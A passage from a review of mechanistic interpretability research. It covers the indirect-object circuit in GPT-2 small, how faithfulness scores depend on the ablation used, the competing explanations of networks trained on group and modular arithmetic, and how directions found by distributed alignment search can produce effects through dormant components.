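Copy suppression also explains some of the backup behaviour. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair after ablation. The backup name movers instead attend more to names when the name movers stop copying them. McDougall and colleagues found that this response barely depends on the direction that represents the predicted name, but they did not identify the signal that triggers it. They also did not explain why networks develop copy-suppressing heads.

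### When both names repeat

The three-step algorithm can't handle a prompt in which both names repeat. This happens if a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. Step 2 then discards both names, so a model that followed the algorithm strictly would have to guess.

When Wang and colleagues tested prompts like this one, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original prompts, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4% and the logit difference was 3.64, so the added length did not cause the errors.

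They presented these prompts as evidence that understanding the circuit helps to predict the model's mistakes. The result supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, but the model still ranked the right name higher more than three quarters of the time, which the algorithm can't explain. The closest rival explanation is a graded process in which repetition and position each shift attention between the names without removing either name entirely. Both accounts predict "Mary" on the original prompts, so the 87% isn't evidence for one over the other.

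The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but Wang and colleagues did not trace the circuit on these prompts. Either the same heads solve them by doing something other than the three steps, or other heads help and the circuit is incomplete outside its original templates. In both cases, the algorithm applies to fewer inputs than its general wording suggests.

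### What the faithfulness score depends on

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) remeasured the same circuit's faithfulness while varying details of the test. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads at specific token positions and found a score of 87%. Some other combinations of choices gave scores below 0% or above 100%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
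|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resampling instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for individual prompts | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at specific positions. The test that best matches this description ablates the other connections at those positions. It gave a median well above 100%, which means that removing the rest of the model strengthened the behaviour.

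The last row of the table concerns only arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 4/4.1, or 98%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Small denominators like the 0.1 may explain why a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. But scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model much better on some ordinary prompts than on others.

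Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine the correct circuit. One of their examples is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program instead of trained. It reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One attention head receives a vector directly from the input, which can be written as c + p, where c identifies the character and p its position. The head uses p and ignores c. Whether this connection belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation:

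- **Zero ablation** replaces c + p with 0. The head loses the position and the output is wrong, so the connection seems essential.
- **Mean ablation** replaces c + p with its average over many inputs at the same position. The character part becomes an average, c̄, but p is the same for every input, so the head receives c̄ + p. It ignores c̄ and the output stays the same, so the connection seems irrelevant.

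Miller and colleagues analyze this case using resampling, which agrees with mean ablation for the same reason. Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on anything from the connection, while mean ablation tests whether it depends on anything that varies between inputs. Earlier researchers had reported that three automated methods failed to recover this model's circuit fully. The methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the reference circuit was based on zero ablation. With a reference circuit based on resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

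The same distinction limits what the indirect-object circuit explains. The correct next word is a name in every original prompt and in the three-name prompts used to compute the averages, so mean ablation preserves whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name. The circuit covers how the model predicts one of the two names over the other. A circuit found with zero ablation might also need to include the components that make the model predict a name in the first place.

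### Ranking circuits after ablation

A faithfulness score could still help in choosing the better of two circuits, even if the exact percentage means little. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this. They were concerned about context distortion, their term for the way ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the heads inside it. A circuit might then score well because it tolerates those altered inputs, even if it poorly describes how the model normally works.

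They made variants of the published indirect-object circuit by swapping some of its 963 connections for the same number of others. They ranked the circuits' quality by how often each gave the full model's answer on new prompts while the connections outside it carried resampled activations. They compared this ranking with one from a standard faithfulness score, which is based on how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. The table shows how often the lower-quality circuit got the better faithfulness score.

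| Ablation used for the faithfulness score | Published circuit against a variant | Variant against variant |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Mean | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Zero | 3.9% | 19.5% |

When zero ablation misranked two variants, the one ranked higher matched the model's answers 15 percentage points less often, on average, than the other. Across four language-model tasks, faithfulness under resampling also misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits found by the same automated search method.

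Geng and colleagues tested whether context distortion was responsible by taking 100 misranked pairs from several tasks and restoring some of the replaced signals to their normal values, without changing the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. The search could try up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so some of the corrections may be due to chance. It would be useful to know how often similar restorations overturn correct rankings.

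More fundamentally, their measure of quality also runs each circuit among resampled activations, so it is subject to the same distortion. Some misrankings under resampling may simply reflect the difference between matching a model's answers and matching its probabilities. The higher misranking rates for mean and zero ablation show that the choice of ablation can change which circuit ranks higher, but not that resampling gives the right ranking.

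### Controls for a single ablation

Ablating one component can also mislead for simpler reasons, such as a coding error. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined zero ablation in GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each prompt listed four words and repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. An existing program meant to zero one head's output instead zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the heads had been mixed. With the error fixed, the measured effects of the 144 heads barely correlated with the old ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

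Measuring accuracy could also hide damage. The model was 99.5% accurate at copying, so it could lose a good deal of confidence without giving more wrong answers. On simple addition, the comparison task, it scored 0%, so its accuracy couldn't fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can still change in both cases.

Huang chose five heads using half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five.

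Zeroing the heads clearly damaged copying, but it may have damaged other tasks too. Huang compared the damage to copying with the damage to addition. The difference was larger than for most random sets of heads (p = 0.078), but the evidence was weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, and none was among the induction heads that Wang and colleagues had found in the same model. Zeroing single heads may therefore find heads that many computations depend on, while self-repair hides more specialised ones. Huang did not repeat the test with mean ablation or resampling.

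The damage may also come from the size of the change. Replacing a component's output x with its average x̄ adds x̄ − x to the residual stream, and some layers may be sensitive to any change that large. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) controlled for this by adding the same numbers in shuffled order. The shuffled change is equally large and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the component computed.

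In MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with another type of layer, real and shuffled ablations lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. For the smallest version, the average difference ranged from −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention to mix information between parts of the image, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the control can detect when a component's content matters. The models differed partly because removing a single block from MambaVision did little harm, 0.34 points on average in the smallest version. But when Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type together, the loss was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate losses, so testing components one at a time understated their joint importance, as it had with the name movers.

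### Which parts have held up

None of these tests has overturned the roles of the name movers or the S-inhibition heads. The name movers copy the names they attend to, and the S-inhibition heads affect which names the name movers attend to, mostly by passing on a position. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses this account of both as its reference when studying why GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong. The measurements of the negative name movers also still hold, though what these heads do is now described more broadly as copy suppression.

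The earlier part of the circuit has less support. Wang and colleagues wrote that they had skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. They also didn't establish how an induction head, which normally helps to predict the next token, signals a position in this circuit. Later studies mostly retested the circuit as a whole, so few experiments have tested the roles of these heads, which is partly why those roles haven't been overturned.

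The circuit as a whole still does well on a lenient test. With the connections outside it resampled, it gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of Geng and colleagues' held-out prompts. This supports the claim that the circuit's connections are enough to choose the right name on this kind of prompt, though circuits built from other components might also pass. The claim that the circuit is complete failed in the original paper, and the three-step algorithm doesn't explain why the model succeeds when both names repeat.

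## Successive explanations of networks trained on group arithmetic, from 2023

Small networks trained on arithmetic with a limited set of numbers have produced one of the longest chains of revised explanations in the field, even though it should be easier to find out which procedure they use than how GPT-2 small picks a name. The arithmetic networks have a finite list of inputs, and mathematicians know several procedures that would give the right answers. Researchers could test their account of GPT-2 small only on samples of sentences.

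### Addition as rotation

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a modulus P, as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking.

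Nanda and colleagues explained the trained network with trigonometry. Its embedding turns each number a into an angle wa and supplies cos wa and sin wa. Here w = 2πk/P, and the whole number k is the frequency. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The final matrices give each possible answer c the score

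cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

which is largest when c = a + b. They called this procedure Fourier multiplication. With a single frequency, two wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies. The near misses differ from one frequency to the next, so only the right answer does well on all five.

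A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The MLP's output also contained cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), and each fit explained at least 93% of the variance.

This is strong evidence about what the network represents at the start, after the MLP and at the end. The evidence was weaker for the step in which the network multiplies one number's cosine by the other's. The MLP's neurons can't multiply two inputs directly, because each neuron adds up its inputs and applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Most of the later revisions concern the multiplication step.

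### From rotations to matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the explanation from addition to every finite group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged, each element has an inverse that undoes it, and (ab)c always equals a(bc). The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, S₅, although the order in which two rearrangements are applied matters.

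A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

For modular addition, ρ(a) can be a rotation through the angle wa, because the angles of successive rotations add. An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that doesn't split into smaller representations. Each frequency in modular addition corresponds to one irrep.

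Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use an algorithm they called group composition via representations:

1. Convert a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The identity matrix has the largest trace, so the right answer gets the highest score. For rotations, the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), which is twice the earlier formula. Fourier multiplication thus became a special case of the new account.

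They tested the account on a network with one hidden layer, trained on S₅. The network used two of the group's six non-trivial irreps, sign and standard. The sign irrep is 1 or −1, depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard irrep consists of 4 × 4 matrices. The traces for these two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only them lowered the loss by 70%. The embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible 120, matching the 16 entries of a standard irrep matrix plus the single entry of the sign irrep.

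These results fit steps 1 and 3. For step 2, Chughtai and colleagues reported extracting ρ(ab) from the hidden layer. But a network that reached the same scores without multiplying matrices would also have passed the test on the logits.

### Counting cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on S₅ and on S₆, the group of rearrangements of six objects. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign irrep, where it only means multiplying 1s and −1s. They saw that the numbers entering most neurons' ReLUs took only a few distinct values.

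One of their examples shows why. Write a rearrangement as a list, so that (3 2 1 4 5) has 3 in the first position, and let ab mean "apply b, then a". If b has the number m in position 5, and a has 1 in position m, then ab has 1 in position 5. The example neuron tests for this by adding a value from a to a value from b:

| m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from a, if it has 1 in position m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
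| Value from b, if it has m in position 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two values sum to zero if the two m's match, which means that ab has 1 in position 5. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so detecting them requires other neurons, such as one with the signs reversed. When either neuron fires, 1 can't be in position 5, and the output layer raises the logits of answers that have 1 elsewhere. Together, 25 such tests, one for each number in each position, identify the rearrangement.

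The rearrangements with 1 in position 5 form a coset, the set made by combining every member of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one) with one fixed element. Stander and colleagues concluded that, for each possible answer c, the network in effect counts how many cosets contain both c and the product ab.

In this example, the count is the number of positions in which the lists for ab and c agree, which is also the number of objects that the rearrangement abc⁻¹ leaves in place. For the standard irrep, the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is that number minus one. The right answer agrees in all five positions and has a trace of 4, while an answer one swap away agrees in three and has a trace of 2. Counting cosets and multiplying matrices therefore rank the answers in the same order.

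The evidence from the weights is ambiguous for a similar reason. Any function that depends only on the position of 1 is a constant plus a combination of entries from the standard irrep's matrices, so a Fourier analysis over the group will find that irrep whether or not the network multiplies matrices.

Some of the other evidence does separate the two accounts, because the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. In 128 networks for S₅ and 100 for S₆, over 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of these were almost constant within each coset. The output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons tied to different cosets of related subgroups, which often share an irrep. Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron do what takes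 two in the example. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ without retraining.

The claim that the hidden layer multiplies matrices lost most of its support, but the measurements behind it mostly held up. The same irreps do appear in the weights and logits, and cosets explain why they appear there.

### Grading an explanation with a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues soon cast doubt on the coset account as well, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. They also pointed out that many sets of weights fit the coset description but would make a poor network. For example, the description allows the two values to nearly cancel when they shouldn't.

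They found more structure in the weights. For the standard irrep of S₅, there are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions that the irrep's matrices only ever swap among themselves. Each neuron works with the positions of these points along a line. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example above could be five such positions. A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points u and v. For inputs x and y, these neurons together give the answer z the score

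f(z) = −Σ uᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)v · ReLU[pᵀ(u − v)]

where the sum runs over all pairs and p is the direction of the line. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity, so the first factor is uᵀv. This is largest when u and v are the same point, but then the ReLU is zero and the largest penalties vanish. For a wrong answer, the large values fall on pairs of different points, where the ReLU can be positive, and they lower the score.

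This account combines the two earlier ones and adds an explanation of how the neurons fit together. Wu and colleagues proved that a function which uses a single irrep and is constant on cosets must have the form they found in the neurons' input weights, though neither property alone guarantees that form. The account also explains why networks learn the standard irrep more often than another irrep with matrices of the same size, since the smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for the other.

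To grade the explanation, they turned it into a proof about each network's accuracy, using a method that Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this margin.
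4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds the limit. On these, the real network must be right.

If the margin is 10 and the limit is 3, the right answer is certain to win. If the limit is 12 instead, the pair doesn't count, even if the network gets it right. The proof doesn't assume the explanation is true. A false explanation usually produces an idealised network unlike the real one, which makes the limit too large to prove anything.

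Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy without any explanation, so the proof also has to be faster than that. Because of the explanation's symmetry, the idealised network has the same margin on every pair, so checking one is enough. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. An explanation is therefore graded on both the accuracy it guarantees and the time it saves.

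Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. A proof based on their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but 0% for about half. Among the failures, they found 45 networks that did not fit the explanation, either because the direction p differed between neurons or because some pairs of points had no neuron. For the other 55 of the 100, the guarantee averaged 91.7%. The proof thus revealed networks that Wu and colleagues did not understand, although all of these networks used single irreps and concentrated on cosets.

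A proof based on cosets alone gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for all 100 networks. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, since the bound has to allow for the worst case wherever an explanation leaves something unspecified, and turning an informal description into a proof involves judgement. The result does support the view that the coset account was incomplete. A high lower bound is better evidence for an explanation than a faithfulness score from a sample, because it covers every input, but it doesn't rule out other descriptions of the same weights that would do equally well.

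### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In some of them, they replaced the learned attention with constant attention, which weights both numbers equally. These networks still learned to add, even though attention could no longer help with the multiplication in the original algorithm. Zhong and colleagues named that algorithm Clock and called their explanation of the constant-attention networks Pizza.

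Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. Clock adds the two angles. Pizza takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two points, which lies either at half the sum of the angles or in the opposite direction. Doubling the midpoint's angle removes this ambiguity and gives the sum. A network can do the doubling with absolute values, which ReLU neurons produce easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The logits are

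Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, where P = 12 and each hour is 30°, three sums that all equal 4 come out as follows:

| Sum | Clock's logit for 4 | Pizza's midpoint | Pizza's logit for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 1 | At 60°, 0.87 from the centre | 0.87 |
| 10 + 6 | 1 | At 240°, 0.5 from the centre | 0.5 |
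| 11 + 5 | 1 | At the centre | 0 |

Doubling 60° or 240° gives 120°, the position of 4. But 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, and Pizza gives every answer a logit of 0. No two numbers are exactly opposite when P is 59, but some come close. The network compensates for this by using several frequencies. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in its embedding, and 91.4% with three.

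For each of three isolated circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also proposed two measures for classifying networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity, which compares how the logits respond to small changes in the two numbers' embeddings, was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for one with learned attention. Distance irrelevance is low if the right answer's logit depends on how far apart a and b are, as it should in Pizza. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the learned-attention one.

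This narrowed the claim about Fourier multiplication to networks with enough learned attention. When Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed learned attention back in, the networks shifted from Pizza-like to Clock-like behaviour, and some may have been hybrids. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, fewer than the debate suggests, and most of the others remain unexplained.

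### One template for every network

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that all these networks follow one general procedure. They started from what they call a simple neuron, which receives

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

before its ReLU. The phases φ₁ and φ₂ set where each wave peaks. This is a sum of two waves, whereas Nanda and colleagues had described neurons using products of waves as well. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the ReLU itself turns a sum of waves into a mixture that includes cos w(a + b). Simple neurons therefore help to explain the multiplication step that the earlier account had left vague. They fitted the first layer well in networks with and without attention, and under most training settings, replacing the neurons' inputs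 with the fitted waves did not lower accuracy.

The general procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and only 10 is in both.

With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, the same wave does not repeat exactly within the 67 numbers. A neuron then responds to the numbers near the wave's peaks, a set that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one such set, and adding up the logits picks out the number that belongs to every set.

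For a modulus P, a number of random frequencies proportional to log P is provably enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly in proportion to log P. With a modulus of 66, the networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets.

McCracken and colleagues wrote that "very different pizza or clock circuits" carry out the same abstract algorithm. Their claim is more general than Fourier multiplication or Pizza, and they did not say either was false. This generality is also a weakness, because evidence for the abstract algorithm can't show which circuit a network has. They also suggested that cosets are common to modular addition and rearrangements, but the coset description for S₅ had left too much open to support a useful proof.

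### Discs and doughnuts

Several of the same researchers made a stronger claim in December 2025. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They looked at all the simple neurons of one frequency together. If each neuron has the same phase φ for both numbers, its input is

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

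However many such neurons there are, their inputs depend only on two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint. When plotted for every pair of numbers a and b, they fill a disc.

If the two phases vary independently, the neurons depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, and the pairs (a, b) lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that simple neurons almost surely produce one of these two shapes if the two phases follow the same distribution. Clock would produce a third shape, a circle on which each pair lies at the angle w(a + b).

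They then downloaded a Clock model and a Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had released, and applied principal component analysis to the first-layer neurons of one frequency. In both models, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance. This rules out a torus, which needs four dimensions, but not Clock's circle, which fits in two. However, the pairs (a, b) filled a disc in both models, which is evidence against Clock. The neurons in the Clock model also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a mark of Pizza.

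As a comparison, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a network that places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. Four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus. They also trained hundreds of one-layer networks of each type and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the results for learned attention were 0.034 from those for constant attention and 0.172 from those for the side-by-side networks.

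The claim that the networks learn "the same algorithm" still goes somewhat further than this evidence supports. The theorem assumes simple neurons, so the conclusion that Clock is absent depends on how well that assumption fits the trained networks. In networks with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons also received a wave in a + b, which suggests that attention does a little of the multiplication. Zhong and colleagues' two measures also differed on average between the two kinds of network. The difference in gradient symmetricity was large, but neither measure sorted every network correctly.

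The evidence better supports the view that the two kinds of network share a first-layer geometry and differ in degree. Zhong and colleagues' measurements still hold, but "Clock" is no longer a good label for the model they applied it to. The original account of Fourier multiplication is less affected, because it attributed the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers jointly and the logits still contain the cosines.

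### The dispute in 2026

The Clock and Pizza labels are still in use. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules. They report that every rule that led to grokking produced the Fourier-based computation and not Pizza. But their networks receive the two numbers side by side, the design that produced a torus in the 2025 study, so the result is little evidence about whether Clock and Pizza differ in transformers.

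Their main finding is that two networks can use the same algorithm with circuits of very different sizes. Standard training spread the computation over the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When they rescaled the training signal so that it was equally strong for every neuron, the figure rose to 254. The network still used the same periodic computation, but its test accuracy was about two percentage points lower.

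*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial proof of what networks learn for groups in general. The proof covers a two-layer network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying a ReLU and trains on every possible pair. It shows that, from a random start, training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irrep (along with its complex conjugate, if that is different), which is the pattern Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Within that irrep, the weights also take a simplified form known as rank one, as they do in Wu and colleagues' account. But the theorem doesn't require a finite set of points that the group rearranges, so it doesn't establish cosets. It also leaves open how a network generalises to pairs it hasn't seen.

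Other researchers describe the state of the question differently. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats the claim that trained networks implement the representation-based algorithm as an empirical finding, and lists which irreps they learn as an open problem. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) cites the same literature as a reminder that experts disagree about what a model has learned. The first description is fair if it means that networks build their answers from a few irreps, but too strong if it means that they multiply the representation matrices.

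In 2024, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies equally, whereas addition needs only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to analysing the network with the frequencies suited to addition. With a prime modulus, every number except 0 is a power of one well-chosen number, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A wave that is regular in the exponents looks irregular when plotted against the numbers themselves, so a few frequencies in the exponents appear as a mixture of all frequencies in the numbers. The Othello-GPT probes had failed for a similar reason, when researchers labelled discs by colour instead of by player.

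If the modulus isn't prime, some nonzero numbers have no inverse, so multiplication no longer forms a group. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) divides the inputs into classes and applies the representation account within each. For some moduli, this explains a substantial fraction of a transformer's logits, which is weaker support than the 95% Nanda and colleagues reported for addition.

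## Effects created by patching a learned direction, from 2023

For networks trained on arithmetic, researchers could use group theory to predict which directions to look for. They have no such theory for most concepts in a language model, so since 2023 many have used gradient descent to find the direction. They then patch the activation along that direction from one run into another. If the model's answer changes as it would if the concept had changed, they infer that the direction carries the concept. The closest rival hypothesis is that the patch creates the effect by making the model do something it doesn't do on ordinary inputs.

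### Distributed alignment search

The standard method is DAS, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. Ordinary patching replaces a whole activation, but DAS replaces only a part of it. For a single direction d of length one, the patched activation is

h′ = h_t + [dᵀ(h_s − h_t)] d

where h_t comes from the target prompt and h_s from the source prompt. Everything perpendicular to d keeps its target value.

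To choose d, researchers first write a simple program that they think the model follows. One of its variables might record which of two names came first. They use the program to compute the answer to the target prompt with that variable set to its value from the source prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts d, with the model's weights fixed, until the patched model gives that answer with high probability. For larger subspaces, DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation and assigns a block of the new coordinates to each variable. *Boundless DAS*, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to assign to each variable. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of prompt pairs on which the patched model gives the answer the program predicts.

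The first DAS paper reported perfect alignments for two variables, one for whether two things are equal and one for whether one word entails another. But closer analysis showed that the entailment subspace could be split into parts that identified the individual words, so the perfect score was not enough to establish what the subspace represented.

### One direction, two unrelated halves

Patching along a direction works only if the activation along it differs between the two prompts and changing it affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda pointed out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a direction can meet both conditions even if it is the sum of two components that each meet only one. The "disconnected" component varies with the concept but has no effect on later computation, while the "dormant" component can change the output but has nearly the same value on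 all the prompts. Patching along the sum changes the activation along both, so a difference in the disconnected component changes the output through the dormant one.

The example network has three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, which comes entirely from the third unit. Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5.

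| Direction patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), which has a component of 4/√2 along the patched direction. Moving the target state that far along the direction adds (2, 2, 0), and the output becomes 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. This direction is as good as the third unit if judged by the output, but it works by setting the second unit to 2, and that unit is 0 on every real input.

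### A direction in an unused layer

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task. In this task, the S-inhibition heads (layers 7 and 8) send a signal for the repeated name's position to the name movers (layers 9 and 10), which use it. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, and trained DAS to find the signal at two places between these sets of heads. One was the residual stream after layer 8, which every such signal has to pass through. The other was the MLP in layer 8, to which Wang and colleagues had assigned no significant role.

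The MLP's 3,072 neurons write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity don't affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues could therefore remove the disconnected part of the MLP direction and patch along the rest. In the residual stream, they approximated the disconnected part as the part that the three name movers don't use to compute where to attend. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that, on average, the repeated name had the higher logit after the patch.

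| What they patched | Logit difference removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly favoured the right answer. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues accepted it as a faithful representation of name position, so they did not claim that DAS always fails.

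They also considered whether the MLP result could arise because the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the position and normally cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. They thought this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. This is a useful matched control, since a random layer can't have learned to carry anything. Their argument also implies that such a direction exists in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the computation.

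### Why edits succeed where the fact may not be

Makelov and colleagues repeated the test with facts in GPT-2 XL, using DAS to find directions that would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching the directions they found in MLP layers often worked, but it failed when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. Patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

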